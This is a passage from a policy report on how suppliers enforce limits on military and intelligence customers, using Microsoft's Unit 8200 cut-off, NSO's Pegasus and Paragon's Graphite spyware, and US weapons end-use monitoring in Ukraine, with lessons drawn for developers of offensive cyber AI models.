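On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a much more specific account. Unit 8200 had been storing calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's European servers since 2022, according to the summary in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). People close to the project described its goal as "one million calls every hour", the newspaper Ara reports. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and the company gave the unit a separate, customised area within Azure. According to The Decoder, Microsoft says Nadella was not told what kind of data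 the unit would store there.

Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and described the new allegations as "additional and precise". The officer who spoke to the Associated Press had made the general allegation in February, but the August articles named a unit, a project and the countries where the data was stored, so investigators probably knew which accounts to examine. Someone reporting a forbidden cyber operation to an AI developer might need to be just as specific.

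On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* mentioned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Covington later finished its work without changing its factual findings, according to Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026).

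### What billing and account records reveal

Microsoft reached this decision by reviewing its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, because its privacy commitments barred investigators from opening the customer's files. Most cloud and AI companies keep similar records, even when they promise not to read what customers upload.

| Record | What Microsoft could learn from it | What it leaves open | Equivalent for a cyber model |
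|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and usage figures | How much the ministry stored and when its use rose | What the files contained | Volume of requests by account |
| Data centre location | That the ministry stored data in the Netherlands | Where the people in the data lived | Where the model ran, not where its target was |
| List of services bought | That the ministry used AI services such as translation | Whose words it translated | Which models and tools the unit used |
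| Account details | Which subscriptions belonged to which unit | Whether another unit borrowed them | Which unit sent the requests |
| Emails with the customer | Whatever purpose the customer disclosed | Whatever it kept from Microsoft's staff | Support requests and engineers' notes |

A storage bill reveals little about what the customer is using the storage for. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the data at up to 8,000 terabytes. That could hold nearly 140 million hours of phone calls at an ordinary audio quality of 128 kilobits a second, or about 3.5 million hours of drone video at five megabits a second, and the bill could be the same for either. Leaked Microsoft documents gave a larger figure, 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands, but that covered Israeli military data generally, and it was unclear whether all of it belonged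 to Unit 8200.

Still, volume is relevant to a ban on *mass* surveillance, because scale is part of what the rule forbids. A supplier has good reason to ask questions when a signals intelligence unit stores thousands of terabytes of data and buys translation services. A ban on attacking hospitals doesn't depend on volume. An intrusion into a hospital might not stand out in a cyber command's monthly bill if it cost as little as the runs in AISI's Zero Energy test.

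The journalists' sources supplied much of the missing information about purpose. Smith acknowledged that people outside Microsoft had told the Guardian things that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft's business records then helped it corroborate the story. The company has not published the emails or figures that persuaded it, so outsiders can't judge whether the records would have been enough on their own.

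Microsoft acted without claiming to have proved every allegation, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. An AI developer could likewise reserve the right to suspend an account on reasonable suspicion and then ask the customer for an explanation. That would be easier than proving whose network a secret operation had entered, but a military customer would probably resist a clause that let a supplier suspend service without proof.

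### Employees who knew and employees who could tell

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, says outside journalism prompted Microsoft to act, rather than staff criticism or whistleblowing. This is fair as a criticism of the company's internal channels, but both press investigations used internal Microsoft material, so information from inside the company still mattered.

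Some of the people best placed to know how the ministry used Microsoft's systems worked in the company's Israeli office. The head of that office left in May 2026 after an investigation by global management. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use. A source told the newspaper that the inquiry had also found patterns of use beyond Unit 8200 that Microsoft considered breaches. Microsoft declined to comment.

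In the June 2026 report, Microsoft promised to change how it oversees employees' security clearances in some foreign markets, but it did not explain what had gone wrong. One possible problem is that an employee with an Israeli clearance could learn exactly what a unit was storing and be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States. Anthropic's engineers at the NSA could face the same problem.

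Microsoft also promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts, and it now lets employees report misuse of its technology anonymously. Anonymous reporting would help engineers who are free to describe what they have seen more than those whose evidence is classified.

### A partial cut-off

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report, notes that the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft declined to explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them. In June 2026 Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with cloud services and AI, including translation.

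The unit also had seven weeks to prepare between the Guardian's article and the cut-off. Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data, and Microsoft later confirmed that the customer had transferred its data in August.

Whether Microsoft helped with the data transfer is disputed. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, using screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports the allegation that the transfer began the day after the Guardian's article and that Microsoft enabled it by raising the ministry's data limits. Microsoft opened its review only after that, on 15 August. The company replied that moving the data was the customer's choice and "in no way impeded" its investigation. As of December 2025, the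 regulator was assessing the complaint.

Microsoft's answer is plausible for its own review, since it never intended to open the files. But a European regulator might have had the power to open them, and the transfer could have put them out of the regulator's reach. For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be the audit logs. A contract could require both parties to preserve the logs as soon as anyone makes a credible allegation, before the developer decides whether to investigate.

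### The next supplier

A Microsoft spokesperson said in RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against Microsoft over Israeli data* that the customer now stores the data with another provider. Microsoft did not name the provider. Ynet's sources suggested it was Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to Ynet's request for comment.

Amazon and Google already had a large cloud contract with the Israeli government, called Project Nimbus. According to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025), leaked documents show that the contract expressly bars them from cutting Israel off as Microsoft did. Google has said its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus, but a usage policy is much weaker if the supplier can't suspend a customer who breaks it. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Amazon said it cannot see its customers'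 workloads.

Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus but lost, partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to a Guardian report cited in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Globes estimated that by May 2026 Israeli defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Both sides reportedly still wanted to renew Microsoft's contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year.

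### Did enforcement work?

Berger sees the case as proof that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. He is right at least that a company can cut off a state customer. Microsoft withdrew services from a military intelligence unit during a war, and there is no sign that the unit could have prevented it. Even Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired over protests about the war, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win", although he thought it covered far too little.

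The main reason to call the cut-off a failure is that it came late. The unit had reportedly used Azure for the project for about three years, and Microsoft had already cleared the ministry once. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off did "no damage" to the military's operational capabilities. Officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, though, and Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* said that adapting to a new provider and retraining staff could take months. The unit may therefore have lost some working time, but there is no evidence that it lost the recordings. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but not necessarily the surveillance itself.

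### What would carry over to a cyber model

A developer of offensive cyber AI could also cut off a single unit, which is a milder remedy than ending a whole contract. If each cyber unit had a separate account, the developer could suspend one and keep serving everyone else. To stop the suspended unit from borrowing another account, the developer would also need to ban account sharing and have some way to detect when one unit's work appears under another's name.

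A developer with classifiers could also see more of how a customer uses its product than Microsoft chose to. But a military customer may ask for the privacy that Microsoft gives its cloud customers, and a developer that agreed would have much the same business records as Microsoft.

Timing would be a bigger problem because an AI agent might finish an intrusion in hours, whereas Unit 8200 needed continuing storage for a project that lasted years. If the developer suspended the account seven weeks later, the customer would lose the model but keep any exploits, passwords and stolen files it had already obtained. Suspension could prevent the next forbidden operation, provided the customer had no other capable model.

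Journalists would also be less likely to find out. Unit 8200's project involved staff at a large company and an intelligence agency, and it left a huge archive in Europe. A single intrusion might involve only a few people with clearances, who would risk prosecution for talking. Even a hospital that reported a shutdown might not know that an AI model was involved.

An American developer would have more freedom to suspend an allied country's cyber unit than to suspend Cyber Command. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it had none of the American legal powers that the Pentagon used or threatened to use against Anthropic. The federal government might still get a say, since Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider giving it one in such decisions. Foreign agencies that rely on American models may also try to protect themselves by insisting on a promise like the one in the Nimbus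 contract.

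## Pegasus and Graphite: limits on spyware sold to governments

The rule that Microsoft enforced against Unit 8200 concerned stored phone calls, but makers of commercial spyware have written rules for hacking itself. They sell mostly to police forces and intelligence agencies. An operator secretly installs spyware on someone else's phone to read messages, copy files or listen through the microphone. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Paragon Solutions, a younger company also founded in Israel, makes a rival called Graphite and has promoted itself as the more careful supplier.

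Spyware should be easier to restrict than a general-purpose model. Pegasus works only on phones, and an operator has to enter a phone number to use it. Each use therefore has a specific target from the start, unlike the router research in the depot operation.

### The limits around Pegasus

NSO described its limits in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* and *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023*. Both are good evidence of what the company promised but weaker evidence of what it did.

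The Israeli defence ministry decides who may buy Pegasus. NSO needs one licence to market it to a government and another to export it, and the buyer must sign an end-user declaration addressed to the ministry. This is a form of end-use clause, in which the recipient promises to use a product only for stated purposes. NSO wrote that the ministry had refused several of its applications. The company said these checks review customers and their countries, and did not mention the ministry inspecting individual targets afterwards.

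NSO's contract lets the customer use the system only to prevent and investigate terrorism and serious crime. An annex defines both terms and overrides national law where they conflict. Unlike a "lawful use" term, the contract therefore doesn't let a government use the system to investigate whatever it has made illegal, such as insulting the king. In the 2023 version, serious crimes include trafficking, violence, child pornography, organised crime and "financial crimes". A separate definition of national security threats excludes anything that merely embarrasses the government. NSO also listed a ban on targeting foreign governments' officials.

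Some of these terms are easy to apply. A kidnapping is a serious crime, and a foreign minister is a foreign official. "Financial crimes" is vaguer. A government that had charged an investigative reporter with tax fraud could say the contract allowed it to hack her phone, and NSO could answer that another clause forbids targeting people for their political opinions. To settle the dispute, someone would have to read the case file and judge whether the tax charge was genuine.

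NSO also limited Pegasus by country. In 2021 it had a list of more than 55 countries it would not sell to, and by 2023 the list had 58. It could limit where approved customers used the system and how many phones they could monitor. NSO wrote that it built these limits into each customer's copy, in a part of the software the customer could not reach. Pegasus also checked each phone against a blocklist and uninstalled itself if it found a match.

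Finally, NSO could investigate a customer and cut it off. The company said it had a remote "kill switch" that disconnected every infected phone and that the customer could not reverse. By NSO's account, then, its customers, including military and intelligence agencies, had bought a system that a foreign company could switch off. Anthropic denied having any such power over Claude on the Pentagon's networks, but the government still treated possible interference as a reason to exclude the company. NSO's customers may have had little choice, because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits and customers depend on their supplier for new ways in. Most governments also have fewer alternatives than the Pentagon does.

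### The block on American phone numbers

NSO said for years that Pegasus could not hack phones with American numbers. *The New York Times* reported in January 2022 that Israel had required this restriction. The rule was unusually clear because two people looking at the same number would agree on whether it was covered, and the software could apply the rule without any information about the customer's investigation.

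In December 2021 Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware to hack the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees, who were based in Uganda or worked on matters concerning the country. Apple had warned them about the hacking. NSO's block on US numbers did not protect them because their phones had foreign numbers. According to Reuters, they were still easy to recognise as American officials because they had linked their state.gov email addresses to their Apple accounts. NSO said it had no indication that its tools were involved, but it cut off the relevant customers and promised to investigate.

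A phone number is a poor stand-in for nationality because the prefix shows only where the line was issued. Diplomats abroad often use local SIM cards, so the block missed some of the Americans a foreign intelligence service would most want to hack. It could also protect the wrong people, such as a Colombian drug trafficker who bought a SIM card in Miami. Canada and much of the Caribbean share the +1 prefix with the United States, so a block that covered only American numbers would also have to check the area code.

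If the contracts at the time did not separately protect foreign officials, the customer may have hacked American diplomats without breaking any of NSO's rules. The software applied the phone-number rule as written. An AI developer could make the same mistake by blocking only internet addresses registered in a friendly country, since that country's embassy in Moscow may use a Russian internet provider.

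By 2023 NSO had added an email check designed to keep customers from targeting certain government officials and military personnel. The company did not link the check to Uganda, but a search for state.gov addresses should have caught the employees Reuters described. It would have missed a diplomat who used a private email address on a personal phone.

NSO could also change the block. *The New York Times* reported that NSO had offered American agencies a version called Phantom, which could hack American numbers, and that Israel had allowed NSO to sell it to them. This flexibility is useful when one customer has a legitimate need that others do not, but it also means the restriction lasts only as long as the supplier and its government want to keep it.

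### NSO's own figures on misuse

NSO's first two transparency reports are unusual in giving numbers, although they count things differently.

| | Report published in 2021 | Report published in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries |
| Reports of misuse | 12 in 2020 | 39 since January 2021 |
| Investigations | 5, after a preliminary review of all 12 | 19 since 2021 |
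| Customers cut off after investigation | 5 since 2016 | 6 suspended or terminated in two years |
| Revenue lost | More than $100 million | $57 million |

Of the five investigations from 2020, one ended in termination, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still open when NSO published the figures. The company had also stopped dealing with five other customers over human rights concerns.

These numbers are the best evidence that NSO sometimes enforced its rules. The six later cases cost it an average of $9.5 million each, a large loss to accept just for appearances. But the numbers also suggest that its vetting did not work very well. If NSO had about 60 customers, it cut off roughly one in ten within two years, even though it had vetted them all beforehand. The customers it cut off were not all authoritarian governments. NSO told a European Parliament committee that it had ended at least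 one contract with an EU country after abuse, according to a Politico report relayed by 9to5Mac.

In 2021 NSO also wrote that allegations of misuse over three years amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the times customers had used Pegasus. That figure counts allegations rather than misuse. Someone has to discover a hack before alleging misuse, and Pegasus is designed to prevent discovery. Outsiders prompted all but one of the cases NSO examined in 2020, and in 2023 it wrote that they were still the source of the "vast majority" of recent allegations. So NSO could switch off a customer, but it usually learned of possible misuse from journalists, campaigners or whistleblowers.

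NSO wrote in a report covering 2024 that it had opened three misuse investigations. Its January 2026 report gave no numbers for customers it had investigated, suspended or terminated. It also left out the total number of customers, as TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* points out. TechCrunch asked a spokesperson for the missing figures but had not received them by publication.

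### How outsiders found the abuse

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, first identified Pegasus in 2016. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, had received text messages with suspicious links and forwarded them to the group instead of tapping the links. Later versions of Pegasus could infect a phone without the owner doing anything. These "zero-click" attacks left victims with no suspicious message to forward, so detection depended more on the companies whose services carried the attacks and on researchers who could examine phones.

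In 2019 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, discovered that Pegasus had targeted about 1,400 of its users. It was well placed to notice because Pegasus used its servers to reach victims. WhatsApp knew who those users were and could warn them without NSO's help or any customer's permission. This kind of detection could work even if an AI developer could not see how customers used its system, but the developer would have no control over it.

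The largest set of allegations came in 2021 from the Pegasus Project, a group of more than 80 journalists. According to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*, the journalists had more than 50,000 leaked records of phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected for surveillance. Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that analysts identified over 1,000 people from the list, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and more than 600 politicians and officials. NSO disputed that it was a list of Pegasus targets. Researchers had to examine a phone to establish that it had been hacked, because a number's presence on the list did not prove it.

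Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018, and found that someone had hacked it a few days after his death. According to Forbidden Stories, NSO had written that its technology "was not used to listen, monitor, track or collect information" about Khashoggi or the relatives named in the journalists' questions. The denial might not have covered a fiancée, but it was surprisingly firm for a company that said it could not see how customers used its product.

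The Wire, an Indian news site that took part in the project, asked how NSO could have cleared its customers in less than a day. To rule out a particular phone number, the company would presumably have had to search every customer's logs, which it said it could do only with permission. Its denials are not very reassuring, because NSO may simply have asked its customers and believed them, had more access than it admitted, or denied the claims without checking.

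Forensic examinations can also miss infections. Android phones do not always keep the records that researchers need, so Citizen Lab thought it likely that Graphite had more victims than it could confirm, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Even when researchers find spyware, they may not be able to tell which government used it, though they can sometimes infer the customer from the servers used in the attack or from who would have wanted the information.

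Researchers would probably find it harder to connect an intrusion to a licensed AI model than to Pegasus. Pegasus customers share one product, so traces on one phone can help researchers recognise it on another. A model can write different code for each operation, and a hospital that discovered the code might be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did. The maker of the hospital's software could still notice that someone was exploiting a flaw and warn its customers, as WhatsApp did. The warning would protect the hospitals, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had broken a contract with an AI developer.

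### Who ran Pegasus?

NSO has always said that its customers operate Pegasus and that it does not know whom they target. When WhatsApp sued in October 2019, NSO claimed immunity, arguing that it had acted for foreign governments. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected that claim in November 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021).

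NSO then resisted giving evidence, arguing that the material contained state secrets it could not legally produce in the United States. WhatsApp won that dispute and questioned NSO's executives in London, according to its lawyers at Davis Polk (2026). An AI developer suing the Pentagon would have more trouble getting evidence, because the US government could invoke the state secrets privilege.

In court papers made public in November 2024, WhatsApp described how the system worked, based partly on testimony from NSO's employees. The customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install". NSO's system then infected the phone by sending it messages, and retrieved its data. Both sides could agree that the customer chose the target, but WhatsApp argued that NSO designed and controlled nearly everything that followed.

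In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the Northern District of California held NSO liable under federal and Californian computer-hacking laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO argued that its clients ran Pegasus, but this did not protect it. WhatsApp did not have to prove that NSO knew who any of the 1,400 users were. EPIC, an American privacy group, emphasises that nobody disputed the attacks had exploited servers in California.

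In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. That October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million because NSO's conduct fell short of the "particularly egregious" standard needed to support the jury's calculation, according to Dawn's *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp*. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That is less than half the average loss NSO reported each time it cut off a customer in 2022 and 2023.

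The injunction probably matters more to NSO than the money. Hamilton permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO had told her that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to an article reproduced by BHRRC, a resource centre on business and human rights. According to *NSO permanently barred from targeting WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware*, she left NSO's customers out of the order because foreign governments were not parties to the case, and left out Facebook and Instagram because she had seen no evidence about attacks on their users.

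The injunction restricts how NSO may hack people but doesn't limit whom its customers may target. It doesn't forbid a government from using Pegasus to read a journalist's messages if the spyware can reach her phone through another company's app. A software company could obtain a similar injunction against an AI developer or customer that had exploited its products, but this would protect the company's users only from attacks through the company's own systems.

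NSO appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, writing that NSO had not made "a strong showing of likelihood of success" on liability, as MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) reports. The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) announced a brief about spyware's threat to free expression. Ten other organisations, including the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), joined Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of WhatsApp. That brief argued for keeping the injunction, according to CPJ (2026).

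The case suggests that running an offensive model on the developer's own servers is legally risky. A developer that carries out the intrusion for its customer is better able to stop it, but may also share liability for it. Federal computer-crime law exempts lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a developer serving the NSA would probably have a defence that NSO lacked, though one serving a foreign agency might not.

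### Graphite and the Italian logs

Paragon tried to avoid NSO's reputation by saying it sold only to a select group of democracies. According to Mishra, its executive chairman, John Fleming, said it did not tolerate customers targeting journalists or members of civil society. Citizen Lab's *Paragon's Spyware* (2025) notes that Graphite also reportedly reads messaging apps instead of taking over the whole phone.

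In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Graphite had targeted about 90 of its users in various countries, including journalists and activists. Citizen Lab had begun its own investigation after a tip from a colleague. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice* (2025) describes how its researchers mapped the servers they believed Paragon and its government customers used for attacks. They gave their findings to Meta and, after WhatsApp warned the victims, examined some of the phones.

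The victims in Italy included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, two activists from a group that rescues migrants at sea. In June 2025, Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee, COPASIR, confirmed that Italian intelligence had used Graphite against the two activists. The committee considered this lawful because the agencies had obtained authorisation as part of their work on illegal immigration.

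That finding illustrates the difference between a target restriction and a "lawful use" term. The activists were members of civil society, so Paragon's rule seems to have prohibited targeting them. The Italian authorities could reply that they had targeted the activists as suspects, not as activists. Paragon would then have to decide whether its rule protected everyone in civil society or only people targeted for their civic work. The broad version is easier to check, but it would also protect a trafficker who ran a charity.

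In Cancellato's case, however, the committee found no evidence that the Italian intelligence agencies had targeted him. It relied partly on Graphite's logs. According to the committee, every operator had to sign in with a username and password, and each use left a record on the customer's servers. Paragon could not see those records, and the customer could not delete them.

A week later, Citizen Lab reported finding Graphite on the phones of two other European journalists, one of whom, Ciro Pellegrino, was Cancellato's colleague at Fanpage. Access Now attributes the targeting of at least three journalists to the Italian authorities. That goes beyond the forensic evidence, which shows that Graphite was used, but not necessarily by whom. Another Paragon customer or an Italian body that the committee did not examine could have been responsible. The committee might also have missed something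 in the logs.

In June 2025, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it had ended its contracts with Italian intelligence after the authorities declined its help in determining whether anyone had used Graphite against a journalist, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Italy's intelligence coordination department replied that it had refused because the check would have exposed its activities to a private company. The committee also disputed Paragon's account of how the contracts ended, saying that Italy had first suspended them and then ended them.

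Paragon had a commercial reason to say that it had ended the contracts, and the Italian government had a political reason to deny this. Whichever account is right, ending the contracts did not establish who had hacked the journalists. It may have made that harder to find out, because Paragon could no longer demand cooperation from the Italian government as a customer.

Paganini (2026) reports in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* that Europeans targeted with spyware face years of litigation and get few answers, because governments treat the surveillance as a matter of national security.

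### What a customer-held log is worth

NSO's arrangement is much like Paragon's. The customer's system keeps an audit log that the customer cannot alter. It records each operator's activity, including the identifiers of the phones they target. NSO can inspect the log during an investigation, but only with the customer's permission.

Such a log is still useful. An operator who knows that a record will survive may be less willing to look up his former wife's phone, and his managers can catch him without involving the supplier. The log is much less useful when the agency has ordered the forbidden operation, because the people who gave the order may also decide who can read the record.

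A tamper-proof log stops the customer from falsifying records but doesn't give anyone else access to them. The supplier therefore needs a contract that penalizes the customer for refusing access. In 2021 NSO wrote that refusing to cooperate with an investigation "shall lead to immediate suspension", but by 2023 it had softened this to say that refusal "can result in" suspension. Under the earlier wording, NSO could have treated a refusal to open the log as a breach in itself, without proving what the log contained. The later wording allows the company to accept the refusal, and a customer paying millions of dollars might expect it to.

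Investigators also need to know whose phone to look for in the log. The committee could search for Cancellato's because WhatsApp had warned him and he had gone public. Without the warning, investigators would have had to check the owner of every phone in the log. Even a match would show only that an operator had targeted the journalist, and investigators would still need the case file to decide whether the agency had a permissible reason.

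A parliamentary committee can solve part of the secrecy problem, because its members may read material that a foreign company should not see. Unlike the company, they also do not depend on the intelligence agency for revenue. But COPASIR, the Italian committee, was assessing whether Italian agencies had followed Italian law. A committee has no obvious duty to enforce a supplier's stricter rule, and the activists' case suggests it may consider a breach of that rule proper.

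The supplier and customer could agree on an independent inspector instead. NSO wrote in 2023 that its procedure for higher-risk customers provided for records that an agreed third party could review after an allegation, but again only with the customer's consent. A better contract would give that consent in advance and limit what the inspector could disclose. The inspector might search the records for one phone number and tell the supplier only whether it was there. Italy could have answered the question about Cancellato this way without showing Paragon any other target. However, a negative answer would be convincing only if the inspector could confirm that the records were complete and that the agency had no second system.

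For an AI model, the log would need more than a list of phones. A useful record of the depot operation would include each command the model issued, the machines it reached and any exploits it wrote. An inspector who knew when a hospital had lost service could search the log for its network's addresses at that time. But even if the customer had followed every logging rule, the search would find nothing if the unit had replaced the addresses with codes or moved the exploit to another system before using it.

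### The suppliers' replies

NSO's main defence is that newspapers report on hacked journalists, while police forces usually keep quiet about the kidnappers and drug traffickers they catch with Pegasus. NSO quotes praise from customers it does not name, including a western European agency that said Pegasus had helped it free hostages. The argument is fair, but it is more relevant to whether governments should have spyware at all than to whether NSO can hold them to its terms.

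NSO admits many of the problems with enforcement. It wrote in 2023 that its processes might not always prevent misuse, and that a private company can demand only so much from a sovereign government. It compared itself to arms manufacturers, which also have limited knowledge of how customers use their products. According to OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*, NSO's lawyers told the Pegasus Project that the company had shut down customers' systems "multiple times" and would do so again.

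TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor's Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* reports that experts from Citizen Lab and Access Now see little evidence of real reform at NSO. The company does not name the customers it drops, so outsiders cannot check whether it dropped the right ones or later reinstated them. Customer confidentiality limits what NSO can disclose, but it could publish the number of investigations without naming anyone, as it did in three reports before omitting the figures in 2026.

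Paragon has been less forthcoming. According to TechNadu's *Paragon Spyware Maker Confirms Selling to the US Government and Allied Nations*, Fleming avoided a journalist's questions about how the company enforced its rules and whether it had ever ended a contract over a violation. Paragon later answered one of these questions in a statement about Italy.

### Graphite and American immigration enforcement

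US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024. The Biden administration stopped the work within weeks to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order. The order bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that creates a significant security risk for the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. ICE reactivated the contract in August 2025, under the Trump administration.

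This limit came from the customer's own government and depended largely on the supplier's record with other customers. It gave Paragon a reason to care about misuse in Italy, since a scandal there could cost it sales in Washington. But the scandal did not stop ICE from resuming the contract seven months after WhatsApp's announcement.

ICE closed its contract with Paragon on 20 January 2026, according to a federal procurement notice. The department told NPR in May that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or the company that had acquired it. It would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through someone else.

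ICE uses commercial spyware. In a letter of 1 April, its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved a tool for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. He certified that it complied with the executive order. As the Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes, Lyons did not name the company or disclose a contract, so the letter does not establish that the tool was Graphite. His description resembles a mission clause, but outsiders cannot compare it with ICE's targets.

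Others have tried to get that information. The news site 404 Media sued for the Paragon contract and received documents with almost everything blacked out. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, asked ICE in a letter how many times it had used Graphite, against what kinds of people and where (HSGAC, 2026). He wrote in July that committee staff had been requesting a briefing since December without a substantive response.

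Paragon may soon have to disclose more. Its American owner, the private equity firm AE Industrial Partners, has merged it with the cybersecurity company REDLattice, which plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, who expects the required filings to make the company easier to hold to account. The filings may disclose lawsuits and the loss of large customers, but they are unlikely to show whose phones Paragon's customers hacked.

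## American weapons and Starlink in Ukraine: limits by place and target

NSO and Paragon could not open a customer's logs without permission. The United States government has more means of enforcing limits on the weapons it supplies: a statute, inspectors posted abroad and the power to withhold the next delivery. It has also tried to limit where the missiles it supplies to Ukraine may land. SpaceX, a private company, has set geographic limits on Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use to communicate and control drones.

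### What the law requires

According to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, a recipient of American weapons may break the legal conditions attached to them by using them for an unauthorised purpose, passing them to someone else without permission, or failing to keep them secure. If the two governments have not agreed on permitted purposes, those in the Arms Export Control Act apply, including internal security, legitimate self-defence and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

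"Legitimate self-defence" is too broad to work as a target restriction. An invaded country can reasonably argue that it covers bombing the invader's airfields, however far they are from the front. The Act therefore works much like a "lawful use" term, and a supplier that wants a narrower limit has to write one. GAO describes an investigation into whether a foreign partner had used an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation because the transfer agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use.

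The Leahy law bars American assistance to a foreign military or police unit if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture. The unit can become eligible again if its government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. The law lets the United States exclude one unit and keep supplying the rest, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. But eligibility depends on a unit's past conduct, and the law doesn't limit whom an eligible unit may attack. The State Department also doesn't apply the law to weapons that a government buys with its own money.

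### What inspectors count

The government runs two monitoring programmes. Under Golden Sentry, Pentagon staff at American embassies check weapons the government itself transferred. Under Blue Lantern, the State Department checks weapons that companies sold directly, before licensing, after licensing and after shipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, fewer than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable.

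Golden Sentry inspectors mainly check that the recipient still has the item. For most weapons, embassy staff need to make only one routine check a quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive items such as Stinger and Javelin missiles, they must inspect the storage site and count every item by serial number each year. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

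These checks count unfired missiles, so they can reveal a theft but can't establish what a missile hit. GAO found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes, although the Act calls for reasonable assurance against such use as far as practicable. Two years later, the Pentagon was still arranging with the State Department to study the problem.

Inspectors in Ukraine had trouble even counting American equipment. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) found that inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive items sent to Ukraine, or 59 per cent by value. There were too few inspectors, they could not travel freely, and until December 2022 the Pentagon had no procedure for this work in a war zone.

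The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reported that by May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12 per cent, worth $200 million. Part of the improvement came from letting Ukrainian forces count the items themselves and report the results. GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) noted that the Pentagon had not assessed whether its modified monitoring was good enough to guard against loss or misuse. Self-reporting makes the records more complete, but it is weak evidence when the customer wants to hide something.

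Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries were harder to track. The inspector general's follow-up found no inventory data for 30 per cent of the sensitive items that allies had passed on. By April 2024 the State Department had approved 217 such transfers, but GAO found that Pentagon officials often did not learn of them until the items entered Ukraine, if at all. An AI developer would have a similar problem if an integrator passed the developer's model to another agency.

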